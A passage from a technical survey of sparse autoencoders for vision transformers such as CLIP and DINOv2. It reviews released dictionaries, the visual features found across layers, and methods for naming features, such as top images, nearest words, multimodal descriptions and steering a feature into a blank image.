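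Prisma's toy checkpoints are small vision transformers to interpret, not dictionaries. They have one to four layers, and some have no MLPs. They run on modest hardware, and a one-layer network has few enough parts that someone could hope to trace them all.

The SAE that took five hours to train has an unusually detailed information page, *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*. The SAE has 49,152 features, of which 64 are active per image. They explain 84% of the variance, and none are dead. The page lists 110 million training images, which would be about 86 passes through ImageNet. It also lists an L1 coefficient of 0.3 but an L1 loss of zero, so the coefficient is probably a leftover setting that had no effect.

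The features in Prisma's SAEs seem to be clearer at some layers than others. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 with SAEs of the same design whose weights are random. For features that fire on fewer than 0.1% of images, it shows ImageNet pictures from several activation levels. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The comparison was visual, unscored and limited to selected features, so it doesn't justify avoiding the middle layers, but their features are worth inspecting before relying on them.

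### Reconstructions that lower the loss

Joseph and colleagues found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction sometimes lowered the model's loss. This is surprising because the reconstruction leaves out information and the later layers were never trained on it. Fry had seen the same effect earlier with his CLIP dictionary.

One possible explanation is that the SAE removes noise. With a limited number of features, it keeps the strong, recurring parts of an activation and drops small ones that may only interfere with later layers. Another explanation, which may also account for Fry's result, is that the SAE discards directions that ImageNet doesn't use. Only the first explanation would lead us to expect an improvement on other kinds of images. On Qin and colleagues' benchmarks, reconstructions from a Prisma SAE slightly reduced CLIP's average accuracy, which is at least weak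 evidence for the second.

The loss can also fall without any improvement in the model's decisions. CLIP rescales each image vector to length 1 before comparing it with text. Suppose that 16% of a vector's squared length lies in a direction unrelated to any of the class sentences, and the reconstruction leaves that part out. After rescaling, every similarity is larger by a factor of 1/√0.84, or about 1.09. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before computing the loss, so with two classes and a lead of 0.02 for the correct one:

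before: ln(1 + e^−2.00) ≈ 0.127

after: ln(1 + e^−2.18) ≈ 0.107

The loss is 16% lower, but CLIP picks the same class as before. If the wrong class had been ahead, the loss would have gone up. Reporting accuracy alongside the loss would therefore help. A useful control would be to replace the SAE with a projection onto ImageNet's main principal components. If that lowered the loss by the same amount, sparsity would explain little of the drop.

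A perfect reconstruction would leave the model's loss unchanged. A drop in loss means that the SAE has changed the model's behaviour, even if the change helps, so it isn't purely an advantage when choosing a dictionary.

### CLIP-Scope

CLIP-Scope is named after Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma language models. The release post, *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, describes eight SAEs, each trained on the residual stream at a different layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14. Each SAE has 65,536 features, with 32 active per token, and was trained on 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million images. Each image has 257 tokens (256 patches and the CLS token), so training used each image about once.

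CLIP-Scope's training images come from LAION-2B, the web collection on which this version of CLIP was trained. CLIP-Scope should therefore be less affected by the ImageNet problem than Prisma's dictionaries, and is probably the better starting point for studying CLIP on varied images. The developers also saved a copy of each SAE about every 100 million tokens, so researchers can follow how the features form. At four bytes per weight, one SAE takes up about 540 megabytes, and the eight finished ones take up about 4.3 gigabytes.

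The developers' early tests suggest that layer 20 has the most specific features, and they propose it as an alternative to layer 22, which earlier projects used more often. They also found that tokens near the edge of an image were easier to reconstruct than those in the middle, presumably because the main subject is usually there. They acknowledge that none of these findings is rigorous.

### Code and demos from Ohio State

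*SAE-V* is a collection of three SAEs from the OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team behind Stevens and colleagues' paper. They cover CLIP, DINOv2 and BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for biology. The CLIP and DINOv2 dictionaries are the same size, were trained on the same photographs and decompose the same layer, so they suit comparisons of the two encoders. However, Stevens and colleagues chose the penalty and learning rate by inspecting the resulting features rather than by a fixed score.

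The team also built two web demos, one for bird classification and one for labelling the parts of a scene. The user selects image patches, such as those on a bird's wing. The demo adds up each feature's activation over those patches and shows ImageNet pictures that strongly activate the features with the highest totals. The user can then turn a feature down and see whether the prediction changes. The bird demo uses a classifier for 200 species that is right 79.9% of the time, so some of its mistakes are unrelated to the SAE. Hugging Face listed both demos as "sleeping" in May 2026, which normally means they restart when somebody visits.

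The training code is OSU NLP Group's *saev*, a package that works with any vision transformer. Its recorded history goes back through Fry's code to Joseph Bloom's SAE code for language models. The last recorded changes date from around November 2025, and Samuel Stevens made all 317 of the previous year's commits (saved changes), so upkeep depends heavily on one person. The licence is a little unclear because Stevens and colleagues list MIT, which allows almost any use with attribution, on their project page, but the repository's citation file lists CC-BY-4.0.

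### Other research code

The repository sae-for-vlm contains Pach and colleagues' code for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* and the data from their user study. It is the obvious choice for comparing dictionary sizes or trying Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP. The paper's download page has a short script that fetches all the SAEs, but the page doesn't list their encoders or layers, so users have to match the files to the experiments in the paper.

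Hyesu Lim and colleagues wrote the PatchSAE code to study how CLIP changes when it is adapted to new tasks. Their SAE, trained on ImageNet, has 49,152 features and decomposes all the tokens at the second-to-last layer of CLIP ViT-B/16. It is useful for locating features within an image.

Overcomplete, a library by Thomas Fel and colleagues, is mainly for training new dictionaries. It provides ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, archetypal and matching-pursuit SAEs through one interface. It also includes older methods such as non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations by adding parts together and never subtracting them. This range makes it a good choice for testing whether a result depends on the kind of dictionary.

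| Release | Encoder and layers | Tokens | SAE type and number of features | Training images | Licence | Latest known update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma | CLIP ViT-B/32, all 12 layers | CLS, patches or both | ReLU or TopK; 49,152 | ImageNet | None on the CLS model's page | June 2025 |
| CLIP-Scope | CLIP ViT-L/14, 8 of 24 layers | CLS and patches | TopK; 65,536 | LAION-2B | None in the post | None in the post |
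| SAE-V, CLIP | ViT-B/16, layer 11 of 12 | Patches | ReLU with L1; 24,576 | ImageNet | MIT for the code | February 2025 |
| SAE-V, DINOv2 | ViT-B/14, layer 11 of 12 | Patches | ReLU with L1; 24,576 | ImageNet | MIT | February 2025 |
| sae-for-vlm | Large CLIP, several layers | CLS | BatchTopK, with or without Matryoshka; 768 to 49,152 | ImageNet | None on the download page | None on the download page |

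If a release has no licence, its creators keep their rights by default, so it is safest to ask them before redistributing the files or building a product on them.

### Matching a dictionary to its encoder

A dictionary fits only one set of encoder weights, and many different sets are called "CLIP". Prisma's SAEs are for weights trained on the DataComp dataset, CLIP-Scope's are for weights trained on LAION-2B, and Stevens and colleagues used the original CLIP. Encoders of the same size have vectors of the same width, so the wrong dictionary may run without an error message, but its features will be meaningless.

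Layer 11 is the last of CLIP's 12 layers in Prisma, which counts from zero, but the second-to-last in Stevens and colleagues' numbering, which starts from one. The input vectors also need the same preparation as in training. For Stevens and colleagues' SAEs, this means subtracting the average vector and scaling each result to length 1. Without the scaling, the features will be too strong or too weak, and some will fire when they shouldn't.

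The DINOv2 dictionary is a Python pickle file, a format that can run hidden code when opened. Hugging Face's scan lists only three ordinary components in this file. Prisma's SAE for TinyCLIP, a compressed CLIP, uses the safetensors format, which stores only data.

### Releases from 2026

Several newer releases cover other encoders, though many are for specialised images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained a Matryoshka SAE on DINOv3's vectors for CT and MRI scans. The download, SAIL, has nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features, with 5, 10, 20 and 40 active at a time. It also includes an SAE for BiomedParse, a medical image model. The DINOv3 dictionary is useful for radiology, but there is little reason to expect it to have features for dogs or cars.

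*Feature Atlas* is a website where you can browse all 12,288 features of an SAE for the smallest standard DINOv3 model, and see each feature's nearest neighbours, without installing anything.

Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues released an SAE trained on DINOv2's second-to-last-layer activations for insect photographs in *SAE Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026). They use its features for traits such as wing veins and body colour to help a multimodal language model describe the insects.

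*ViSAEBench*, by Gohil, Sheng and Feng, is the release with the most directly comparable encoders. It provides 60 SAEs trained on ImageNet using five encoders of the same size, along with code for seven quality measures. The choice of encoder explained over 60% of the variation on five of the seven measures, while the SAE's settings were the main factor only for reconstruction error. Results from testing a new SAE design only on CLIP therefore may not hold for DINOv2.

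*SAE Checkpoints for Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2026) provides one TopK SAE for each of several vision and vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL. The SAEs were trained on COCO-Caption, a set of captioned everyday photographs. The accompanying paper uses them to study why multimodal chatbots are bad at matching images with text, so they are most useful for comparing chatbots with ordinary encoders.

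### What is still missing

Open dictionaries cover CLIP ViT-B/32 much better than any other model. CLIP-Scope covers only 8 of the 24 layers of its larger model. For CLIP ViT-B/16, PatchSAE and the SAE from Stevens and colleagues both decompose the second-to-last layer, so someone who wants to follow a concept from layer to layer in that model would have to train most of the dictionaries.

The DINO family has a similar gap. The ImageNet and insect dictionaries for DINOv2 were both trained on activations from near the end of the network, so they don't cover the early layers, where one would look for edges and textures. DINOv3 has no well-documented set of dictionaries trained on ordinary photographs at several depths.

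Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs on SigLIP 2, and *From Activation to Intervention* did too, but none of the releases above includes a layer-by-layer set for it like Prisma's for CLIP. Most of the dictionaries decompose the residual stream. Prisma also has SAEs for MLP outputs, which are useful for finding out which part of a layer produced a feature.

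## Which visual concepts do the dictionaries contain?

Papers on vision SAEs usually name a handful of features and leave tens of thousands unexamined, but Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) sorted about 6,600 by hand in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They trained TopK SAEs at every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on class labels (the "supervised" model below), and took 200 features from each layer. Their categories include lines, shapes, colours, textures, objects, backgrounds and positions in the image, and a "semantic" category for consistent themes that are hard to put into one word. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), studies a single DINOv2 dictionary of 32,000 features, which anyone can browse online. The features described in these two papers, and in those by Stevens and colleagues and by Pach and colleagues,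 cover most of the things a person might point out in a photograph.

| Kind | What the feature responds to | Encoder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Polka dots | CLIP | Pach and colleagues |
| Part | Foreheads of various animals | Supervised | Kim and colleagues |
| Object | Toilets | DINOv2 | Stevens and colleagues |
| Scene | Hockey | CLIP | Pach and colleagues |
| Written text | Graffiti | Supervised | Kim and colleagues |
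| Style | Artistic distortion | DINOv2 | Fel and colleagues |
| Place | Brazil | CLIP | Stevens and colleagues |
| Event | Accidents | CLIP | Stevens and colleagues |
| Position | The left side of an object | Supervised | Kim and colleagues |

The categories overlap. Pach and colleagues also found a shipwreck feature, which could count as an object or a scene. The graffiti feature, an example of written text, doesn't show that an encoder represents which words are in a picture, because graffiti is recognisable whatever it says. The same is true of watermarks, another example in the appendix of *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*.

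### How features change with depth

Kim and colleagues found a feature in layer 0, the first layer of the supervised model, that responds to L-shaped corners only when they fit inside a single patch. This makes sense, since a token at this stage mostly contains information from its own patch. A feature's top images are therefore a poor guide to what it detects in the early layers, where the relevant part may be one patch out of 196. Once Kim and colleagues also looked at the top patches, early features that had seemed meaningless became easy to interpret.

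Colours and lines are common in the early layers, and objects become more common in the later ones. The forehead feature, which responds to foreheads on animals that look quite different, comes from layer 5. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, both for the researchers and for 16 non-experts. Some of these features respond to vanishing points or to the narrow space between two objects, which are easy to miss in a grid of example pictures. CLIP and DINOv2 have a similar mix of categories to the supervised model.

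Position features also change with depth. In the early layers of the supervised model, they fire on particular rows, columns or single patches, whatever the picture shows. In later layers, they cover broader, blurrier regions. Fel and colleagues found something similar in DINOv2 when they trained a linear decoder to recover each token's position. The decoder was nearly perfect in the early layers, but its accuracy fell sharply after layer 8. By the final layers, the position information had shrunk to two dimensions, probably horizontal and vertical.

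To trace how simple features lead to complex ones, Kim and colleagues estimated the strength of the link between a feature u and a feature d in the next layer:

importance(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

Here m is the model's score for a class, and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. The link is strong if u is unusually active, d is sensitive to u, and the class score is sensitive to d. Kim and colleagues built what they call a circuit by starting with the most important features in the last layer, finding the features in the previous layer that contributed most to them, and continuing back to layer 0.

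For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the strongest features in layers 0 to 5 respond to green. Features for round shapes appear at layer 6, and features for round fruit by layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appears at layer 9 and persists through the final layer. The supervised model recognises a freight car partly from features for wheels and containers and the graffiti feature, because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti.

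These examples show only the top three features in each layer. In a test on 1,500 images, circuits accounted for an average of 94.1% of the supervised model's class score across many circuit sizes, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. The circuit averages were lower for DINOv2 (85.1%) and CLIP (82.3%). These averages include circuits with far more than three features per layer, so they are better evidence for the method than for any particular small diagram. The method also averages each feature over all tokens, which hides where in the image it was active.

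Two other measurements fit the same progression. In the later layers of all three models, pictures of the same class share more features, while pictures of different classes still share few. Deeper layers also generally need a larger dictionary, or more active features, to reach the same reconstruction quality. But the last two layers need fewer, perhaps because they are so close to the output.

### CLIP and DINOv2

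Broad categories such as "object" can hide large differences between encoders. Stevens and colleagues examined individual features in their matching CLIP and DINOv2 dictionaries and concluded that CLIP has abstract concepts that DINOv2 lacks. The CLIP feature for Brazil responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. A feature for Germany responds to the Brandenburg Gate, the national team's uniforms and Oktoberfest, but not to the similar-looking Belgian flag. A feature for the United States responds to a portrait of George Washington but not to one of Louis XIV.

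Stevens and colleagues then searched the DINOv2 dictionary for a Brazil feature. The closest match fired on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. They got a similar result for accidents. One CLIP feature fires on car crashes, plane crashes, damaged metal and cartoons of crashes. The nearest DINOv2 feature fires on only some of these, and its top ImageNet photographs are unrelated to crashes. DINOv2 has features for visual details of accidents, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but they found none that covered both photographs and cartoons.

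They attribute this difference between CLIP and DINOv2 to captions. This is plausible because people write "Brazil" under pictures of both beaches and flags, so CLIP's training encourages it to represent both with the same direction. DINOv2 learns by matching different versions of a single picture, so its training never directly links two pictures that look different but come from the same country.

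The evidence comes from a few concepts that the researchers chose and inspected by hand. They also began with clear CLIP features and looked for matches in DINOv2, which biases the comparison in CLIP's favour. Someone who began with DINOv2's clearest features might find concepts that CLIP lacks. The absence of a feature also doesn't show that the encoder lacks the information. DINOv2 might represent Brazil with a combination of features, or an SAE with different settings might have a feature for it. The settings are a concern here because Stevens and colleagues chose them by looking at the resulting features.

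A systematic test would start with a list of concepts written before anyone looked at either dictionary, including some that should favour DINOv2. Each concept would need labelled pictures in several styles, plus near misses, such as Argentinian flags for the concept of Brazil. For each encoder, the researchers would pick the best feature using half the pictures, then measure how well it separates the concept from the near misses in the other half. They would repeat this with several SAEs per encoder, matched for sparsity and reconstruction quality. A linear classifier trained on the raw activations would show whether the encoder has the information at all.

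Even a clear difference on this test might not be caused by the captions, because CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on different images. To isolate the effect of captions, researchers would have to compare two encoders trained on the same images, one with captions and one without.

### Nested dictionaries and the tree of life

Concepts such as "bird" and "duck" form a hierarchy, and a Matryoshka SAE is supposed to put the more general ones in its earlier groups of features. When Pach and colleagues tested this on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, later groups tended to be more specific. They take this as a sign that the nested groups can match a human hierarchy, but the match looks weak compared with an exact one.

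The measure is the average depth, in the tree of life, of the closest common ancestor of the species in each pair of a feature's top 16 photographs. A depth of 1 means the two species share only a kingdom, 2 means they also share a phylum, and so on to 5 for a family. If each group of features matched its intended rank, the average depths would be roughly 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Intended rank | Features added | Expected depth | Measured depth | Mean MS |
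|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | 3 | 1 | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| Phylum | 13 | 2 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| Class | 53 | 3 | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| Order | 290 | 4 | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| Family | 1,177 | 5 | 4.06 | 0.24 |

The features intended for kingdoms are already about as specific as a class, and those intended for families are only about as specific as an order. The monosemanticity score rises more steadily, so later features respond to pictures that look more alike, though the organisms in them aren't necessarily more closely related.

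The choice of photographs may explain part of the mismatch. A feature for all birds might fire most strongly on ducks, and its top 16 photographs would then make it look like a duck feature. Sampling photographs from the whole range of activations would reduce this problem. Some of the trend might appear without nesting, because common features are probably broader in any dictionary. Running the same measurement on an ordinary SAE, with its features sorted by how often they fire, would test this.

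Average depth also can't show whether the features form a tree. That would require checking, for example, whether a feature for ducks fires only when a particular earlier feature for birds does.

### What DINOv2's features are useful for

Fel and colleagues studied which dictionary features matter for particular tasks. Their SAE decomposes all 261 tokens that DINOv2 produces for an image (256 patch tokens, the CLS token and four registers). With an average of 8 features active per token, it explains more than 88% of the variance. It is an archetypal SAE, so each feature's direction has to be a weighted average of real activations. In practice, they used weighted averages of 128,000 cluster centres.

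People often use DINOv2 by training a single linear layer W on top of it. If an activation x is approximately Σ fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction, then

Wx ≈ Σ fᵢ(Wdᵢ)

The importance of a feature is its average strength multiplied by Wdᵢ, its effect on the output per unit of strength. This calculation is exact for a linear layer, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error. But the average favours features that fire often. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens at strength 10 has the same average as one that always fires at strength 0.1, even though the rarer feature may be decisive when it fires.

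Classification used more of the dictionary than segmentation (labelling each region of an image), and segmentation used more than depth estimation. This is probably because an ImageNet classifier has so many outputs. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features fired nearly everywhere *except* on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. They stop firing when the animal is masked out of the picture, so they aren't ordinary background detectors.

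Fel and colleagues interpret these features as a kind of negation, meaning roughly that there is a rabbit in the picture but not in this patch. A simpler possibility is that attention spreads information about the rabbit to patches of grass elsewhere in the image, and the SAE may just have learned a separate feature for those grass tokens. Under either explanation, masking the rabbit would remove the feature, and a heatmap of the feature would highlight the background, so a user could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on grass to recognise rabbits.

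For segmentation, the 50 most important features all fired along the edges of things, such as animals' ears, towers and the spines of sea urchins. This is a little surprising, because segmentation also requires identifying each region. Stevens and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionary has features for sand, beds and toilets, and suppressing them changes what a segmentation layer predicts. Averaging over pictures may explain the difference, since edges appear in nearly every picture and features like the one for toilets are relevant to only a few.

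To study depth, Fel and colleagues removed particular clues from images, for example by blurring away shadows, and recorded how the 100 most important features responded. The features fell into three main clusters, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows and gradual changes in lighting, and to sudden changes in the fineness of detail. People can use all these clues to judge distance with one eye closed. Some features responded to a mixture of them. The clusters come from a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, which preserves local neighbourhoods but can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the boundaries may be less sharp than they look.

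The dictionary also contains features that fire only on certain kinds of token. Hundreds fire only on the registers, and many of these respond to properties of the whole image, including lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style. Only one feature fires exclusively on the CLS token. It does so in every image, so it seems to mark the token rather than represent anything in the picture. A dictionary trained only on patch tokens could therefore miss many of DINOv2's features for style and photographic effects.

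### Tokens as mixtures of landmarks

Some of Fel and colleagues' findings don't fit the usual picture of a token as a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions. Three features, for the left, right and bottom of the image, fire across the whole dataset instead of sparsely. Some pairs of features, such as those for white shirts and black shirts, point in almost exactly opposite directions. Overall, the directions are also more alike than random ones would be. This similarity may partly come from the archetypal design, because averages of real activations tend to resemble one another if the activations do.

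Fel and colleagues propose a different picture, which they call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It replaces directions with *archetypes*, which are landmark points in the activation space. The archetypes come in groups, perhaps one for animals and another for colours. A token takes a weighted average within each of a few groups, and then adds the averages together:

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼaᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each active group i

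The token for a patch of brown rabbit fur might be 0.8 × rabbit + 0.2 × fox from the animal group, plus 0.7 × brown + 0.3 × white from the colour group. The rabbit weight can't go above 1, where the animal part of the token reaches the rabbit landmark, whereas an ordinary SAE sets no upper limit on the strength of a rabbit feature. If this account is right, pushing an activation past the rabbit landmark would take it away from anything the encoder normally produces, which could explain why strong edits to features often stop working.

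The weighted averages within one group fill a convex shape whose corners are archetypes. The Minkowski sum of several shapes is the set of all points formed by adding one point from each shape, hence the name.

The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis is based on attention. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1. The layer adds these averages together, which gives the kind of sum the hypothesis describes. But the averaged vectors are different for every image, whereas the hypothesis requires fixed landmarks such as "rabbit". The proof also leaves out the MLPs, which contribute to the residual stream too.

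Fel and colleagues also offer experimental evidence, which they describe as preliminary. When they moved in a straight line from one token to another, they quickly left the region where real tokens lie. When they moved through a chain of neighbouring tokens, they stayed close to that region, but this is nearly guaranteed because the chain is made of real tokens. The straight-line result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is itself convex, and a convex shape contains the straight line between any two of its points. Fel and colleagues allow different images to use different groups, which could make the overall region non-convex, but the test then does little to distinguish their hypothesis from others.

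Another experiment reconstructed the tokens of each image as weighted averages of just 10 archetypes, with lower error than the SAE. Weighted averages are restrictive, but the archetypes were chosen separately for each image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. Ten points also span at most nine dimensions, so nine principal components fitted to the same image would always do at least as well in squared error. The result is good evidence that the tokens of one image occupy few dimensions, but weaker evidence that they are mixtures of landmarks.

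Finally, when Fel and colleagues sorted the archetypes by cluster, those that were active together formed visible blocks, as expected if archetypes come in groups. Sorting by cluster tends to produce some blocks in any data, so the strength of this evidence depends on how much clearer these blocks are than those in a shuffled version of the data.

If the hypothesis is true, the groups are hard to find, because the activations of a single layer generally don't determine the shapes that produced them. In the same way, a line segment of length 2 could be the sum of two segments of length 1, or of segments of length 0.5 and 1.5. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers to narrow down the possibilities, but an SAE trained on one layer doesn't have access to either.

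## How does a feature get a name?

An SAE's features have numbers but no names. When a paper calls one "Brazil" or "toilets", a person or another model chose that name after training, as a guess about what the feature responds to. Checking every feature by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly automate the naming.

### Top-activating images

The simplest method needs only a collection of images. A researcher runs each one through the encoder and the SAE, sorts the images by how strongly they activate a feature, and looks for something that the top 5 or 20 have in common.

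With patch tokens, a feature has one activation per patch, so these first have to be combined into a single score for each image. The mean over patches favours images where the feature is active over a large area, and the maximum favours images with one strong spot. If a feature has an activation of 10 on one of 196 patches and zero on the rest, its mean is about 0.05, which is lower than for an image where every patch has an activation of 0.1.

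Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, automate the last step with a separate, small CLIP model. They average its vectors for a feature's top images and compare the average, x̄, with the text vector t of each name on a list:

score(t) = cos(x̄, t) − cos(x̄, t_empty)

The name with the highest score becomes the label. The second term, the similarity to an empty prompt, is the same for every name, so it doesn't affect which name is chosen. But if the highest score is negative, even the best name fits worse than an empty prompt. The method works for any image encoder, including DINOv2, because the labels come from the separate CLIP model.

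### The nearest word

For CLIP's final output vector, naming can skip the images, because the SAE's decoder directions lie in the space that CLIP shares with text. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, encode the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder T and give each direction d the closest one:

name = the word v with the highest cos(d, T(v))

Rao and colleagues name each feature with the word that CLIP would match most closely to an image containing only that feature. They wanted to use the named features as inputs to a classifier that people can understand.

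The feature named "asleep" responds to sleeping animals of several species, in datasets the SAE wasn't trained on. Participants in a user study found the SAE's features more coherent than CLIP's neurons. Features whose direction lay far from every word were less coherent, so the similarity between a feature's direction and its closest word is also a rough measure of confidence in the name.

The rule always returns a word, even when the vocabulary has no suitable one. Rao and colleagues found two features that were both named "bridges", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary gave the features different names. When the researchers instead removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with famous bridges of those kinds. A reader who saw only these names, without the pictures, might have thought the features were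 about places.

Zaigrajew and colleagues added a validity check to the rule, and only about 2% of the features in their Matryoshka dictionary passed. One that passed is a "smile" feature, whose direction has a similarity of 0.59 to the word and whose top images and captions are all about smiling. The researchers acknowledge that many features don't correspond to a simple concept in their vocabulary.

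The rule also assumes that CLIP represents a concept in the same direction for images and text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Concept, Different Directions* by training one SAE on image vectors and another on caption vectors, then pairing features that tended to be active on the same image–caption pairs. The two baseball features had a cosine similarity of only 0.58, an angle of about 55°, and the two policeman features had 0.50. Some of the gap may arise because paired features don't cover exactly the same concept, but it remained even for the most strongly correlated pairs. The gap can produce a wrong name if it varies between concepts, whereas a uniform gap would lower all the similarities equally and leave the nearest word unchanged.

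Qin and colleagues trained a sparse version of CLIP in which images and text activate the same features, so they can name features without using decoder directions. They compare 98,619 words and name each feature after the ones that activate it most. The top images for the "dog" feature include photographs, logos and pictures of text.

### Asking a multimodal model

A multimodal model can describe a feature in a sentence, without a fixed vocabulary. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, did this for an SAE in the language half of LLaVA-NeXT, a chatbot that accepts images. The same steps work for an image encoder:

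1. Find the five images with the highest mean activation, out of about 47,000.
2. Black out the patches where the feature is inactive.
3. Ask a larger multimodal model what the remaining parts have in common, allowing it to answer that it can't tell.
4. Shorten the answer to a phrase, such as "train tracks".

To test a description, Zhang and colleagues used a segmentation model to outline everything in the image that matched it. They computed the intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the outline and the patches where the feature was active, divided by the area covered by either. The average IoU was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. It was highest for materials (0.39) and lowest for colours (0.10). A low IoU doesn't always mean the description is wrong, since a feature for trains might be active only on their wheels. Human experts judged 75% of a small sample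 of descriptions correct, while GPT-4o judged 89% of a larger sample correct, so automatic judges may accept too many descriptions.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues caption the patches, then have a language model infer the concept from the captions and activations. This also lets them score the explanation by simulation.

### Switching on a feature in a blank image

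All the methods that use top images depend on what else is in those images. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid this by giving a multimodal model a plain white image. At one layer of its image encoder, they add the feature's direction d to every token z:

z → z + αd

The rest of the encoder and the language model then run as usual, with a prompt to describe the "highlighted element" in the image in one sentence. The strength α was chosen using 500 validation features. Black images and random noise gave similar results.

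They tested this on the image encoders of Gemma 3, which uses a version of SigLIP, and InternVL3, with 8,192 features in each SAE. For comparison, they described each feature from its top five images, with the inactive patches either masked or left visible under a heatmap of the activations. In a hybrid method, they showed the model the top images while adding the feature's direction.

Besides IoU, they generated new images from each description and measured how strongly these activated the feature. The AUROC is the probability that a generated image activates it more than a random ImageNet image does, so 0.5 is chance. The CLIP score is the similarity between the description and the active parts of the top images. For a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, the results were:

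| Method | IoU | AUROC | Activation on generated images | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Top images, masked | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Top images, heatmap | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.187 |
| Hybrid, masked | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| Hybrid, heatmap | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.189 |

The blank image did as well as the masked top images on IoU, but IoU is a weak test here. On a sample of 1,000 features, descriptions produced by adding random directions had an IoU of 0.149, against 0.204 for real features, and their CLIP score was nearly as high (0.179 against 0.186). The difference was much clearer with generated images, which had an average activation of 0.008 for random directions and 0.353 for real features. On the generated-image measures, the blank image was the worst of the methods and the hybrid was the best.

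Using the blank white image worked better at a later layer of Gemma 3, where its AUROC of 0.773 nearly matched the 0.782 of masked top images. Larger language models also gave better descriptions. However, the largest, with 27 billion parameters, described a bird in flight when given the blank image with no feature added, so a bird description from it is weak evidence of a bird feature. The two smaller models correctly described a blank picture.

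The blank image works better for backgrounds. Given one feature's top images, the model described a bird perched on a branch, but when the feature was added to a blank image, it described intertwining branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features for which the blank image had the largest advantage in IoU. For Gemma 3, the heatmap method had wrongly labeled a background as an animal in 125 of these cases, and masking reduced this to 23. They selected these features because the blank image did well on them, so the counts don't show how common the error is across the dictionary.

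The method also takes little compute, since there is no image collection to process first. It could be most useful as a check on descriptions from top images, which generally scored higher when they agreed with descriptions from the blank image.

### What makes a feature fire

Masking assumes that the active patches contain what the feature detects, but this can be wrong because attention moves information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature that is most active on a patch of bare floor. They trace the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, which a mask would have hidden. DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features, which fire everywhere except on the animal, would cause the same problem.

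To find which input patches caused a feature to activate, Han and colleagues traced the activation backwards through the SAE and the encoder, dividing the credit among the patches. They checked the result by adding patches to a blank image, starting with those that had received the most credit. This restored the activation faster than starting with the patches where the feature was most active.

They then inspected the first 100 features at each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14. Before layer 9, few features fired away from their cause, and those that did fired only on the CLS token. The share of features firing away from their cause peaked at about 14%, at layer 22. The judgements were subjective, and with a sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 22%. But most features at every layer fired where expected, so masked top images are a reasonable starting point.

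A feature can get the wrong name even when the right patches have been found. Han and colleagues call the floor feature "Despair", but report that it fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. If so, it would miss most pictures of despair, and "frowning face with spilled pills" would be a more accurate name. Changing one attribute at a time can help settle such cases. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of test to check whether features match concepts annotated by people.

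### What a feature contributes to the output

A feature can have a clear cause and still not affect the model's decisions, a limitation of top images that *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. Dreyer and colleagues therefore estimate how much each feature contributes to y, the similarity between an image and a class name:

relevance = a × ∂y/∂a

Here a is the feature's activation, and the product approximates how much y would fall if the feature were ablated. For SAEs on CLIP's last layer, they show that the relevance is roughly proportional to

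a × [cos(d, t) − y × cos(d, x)]

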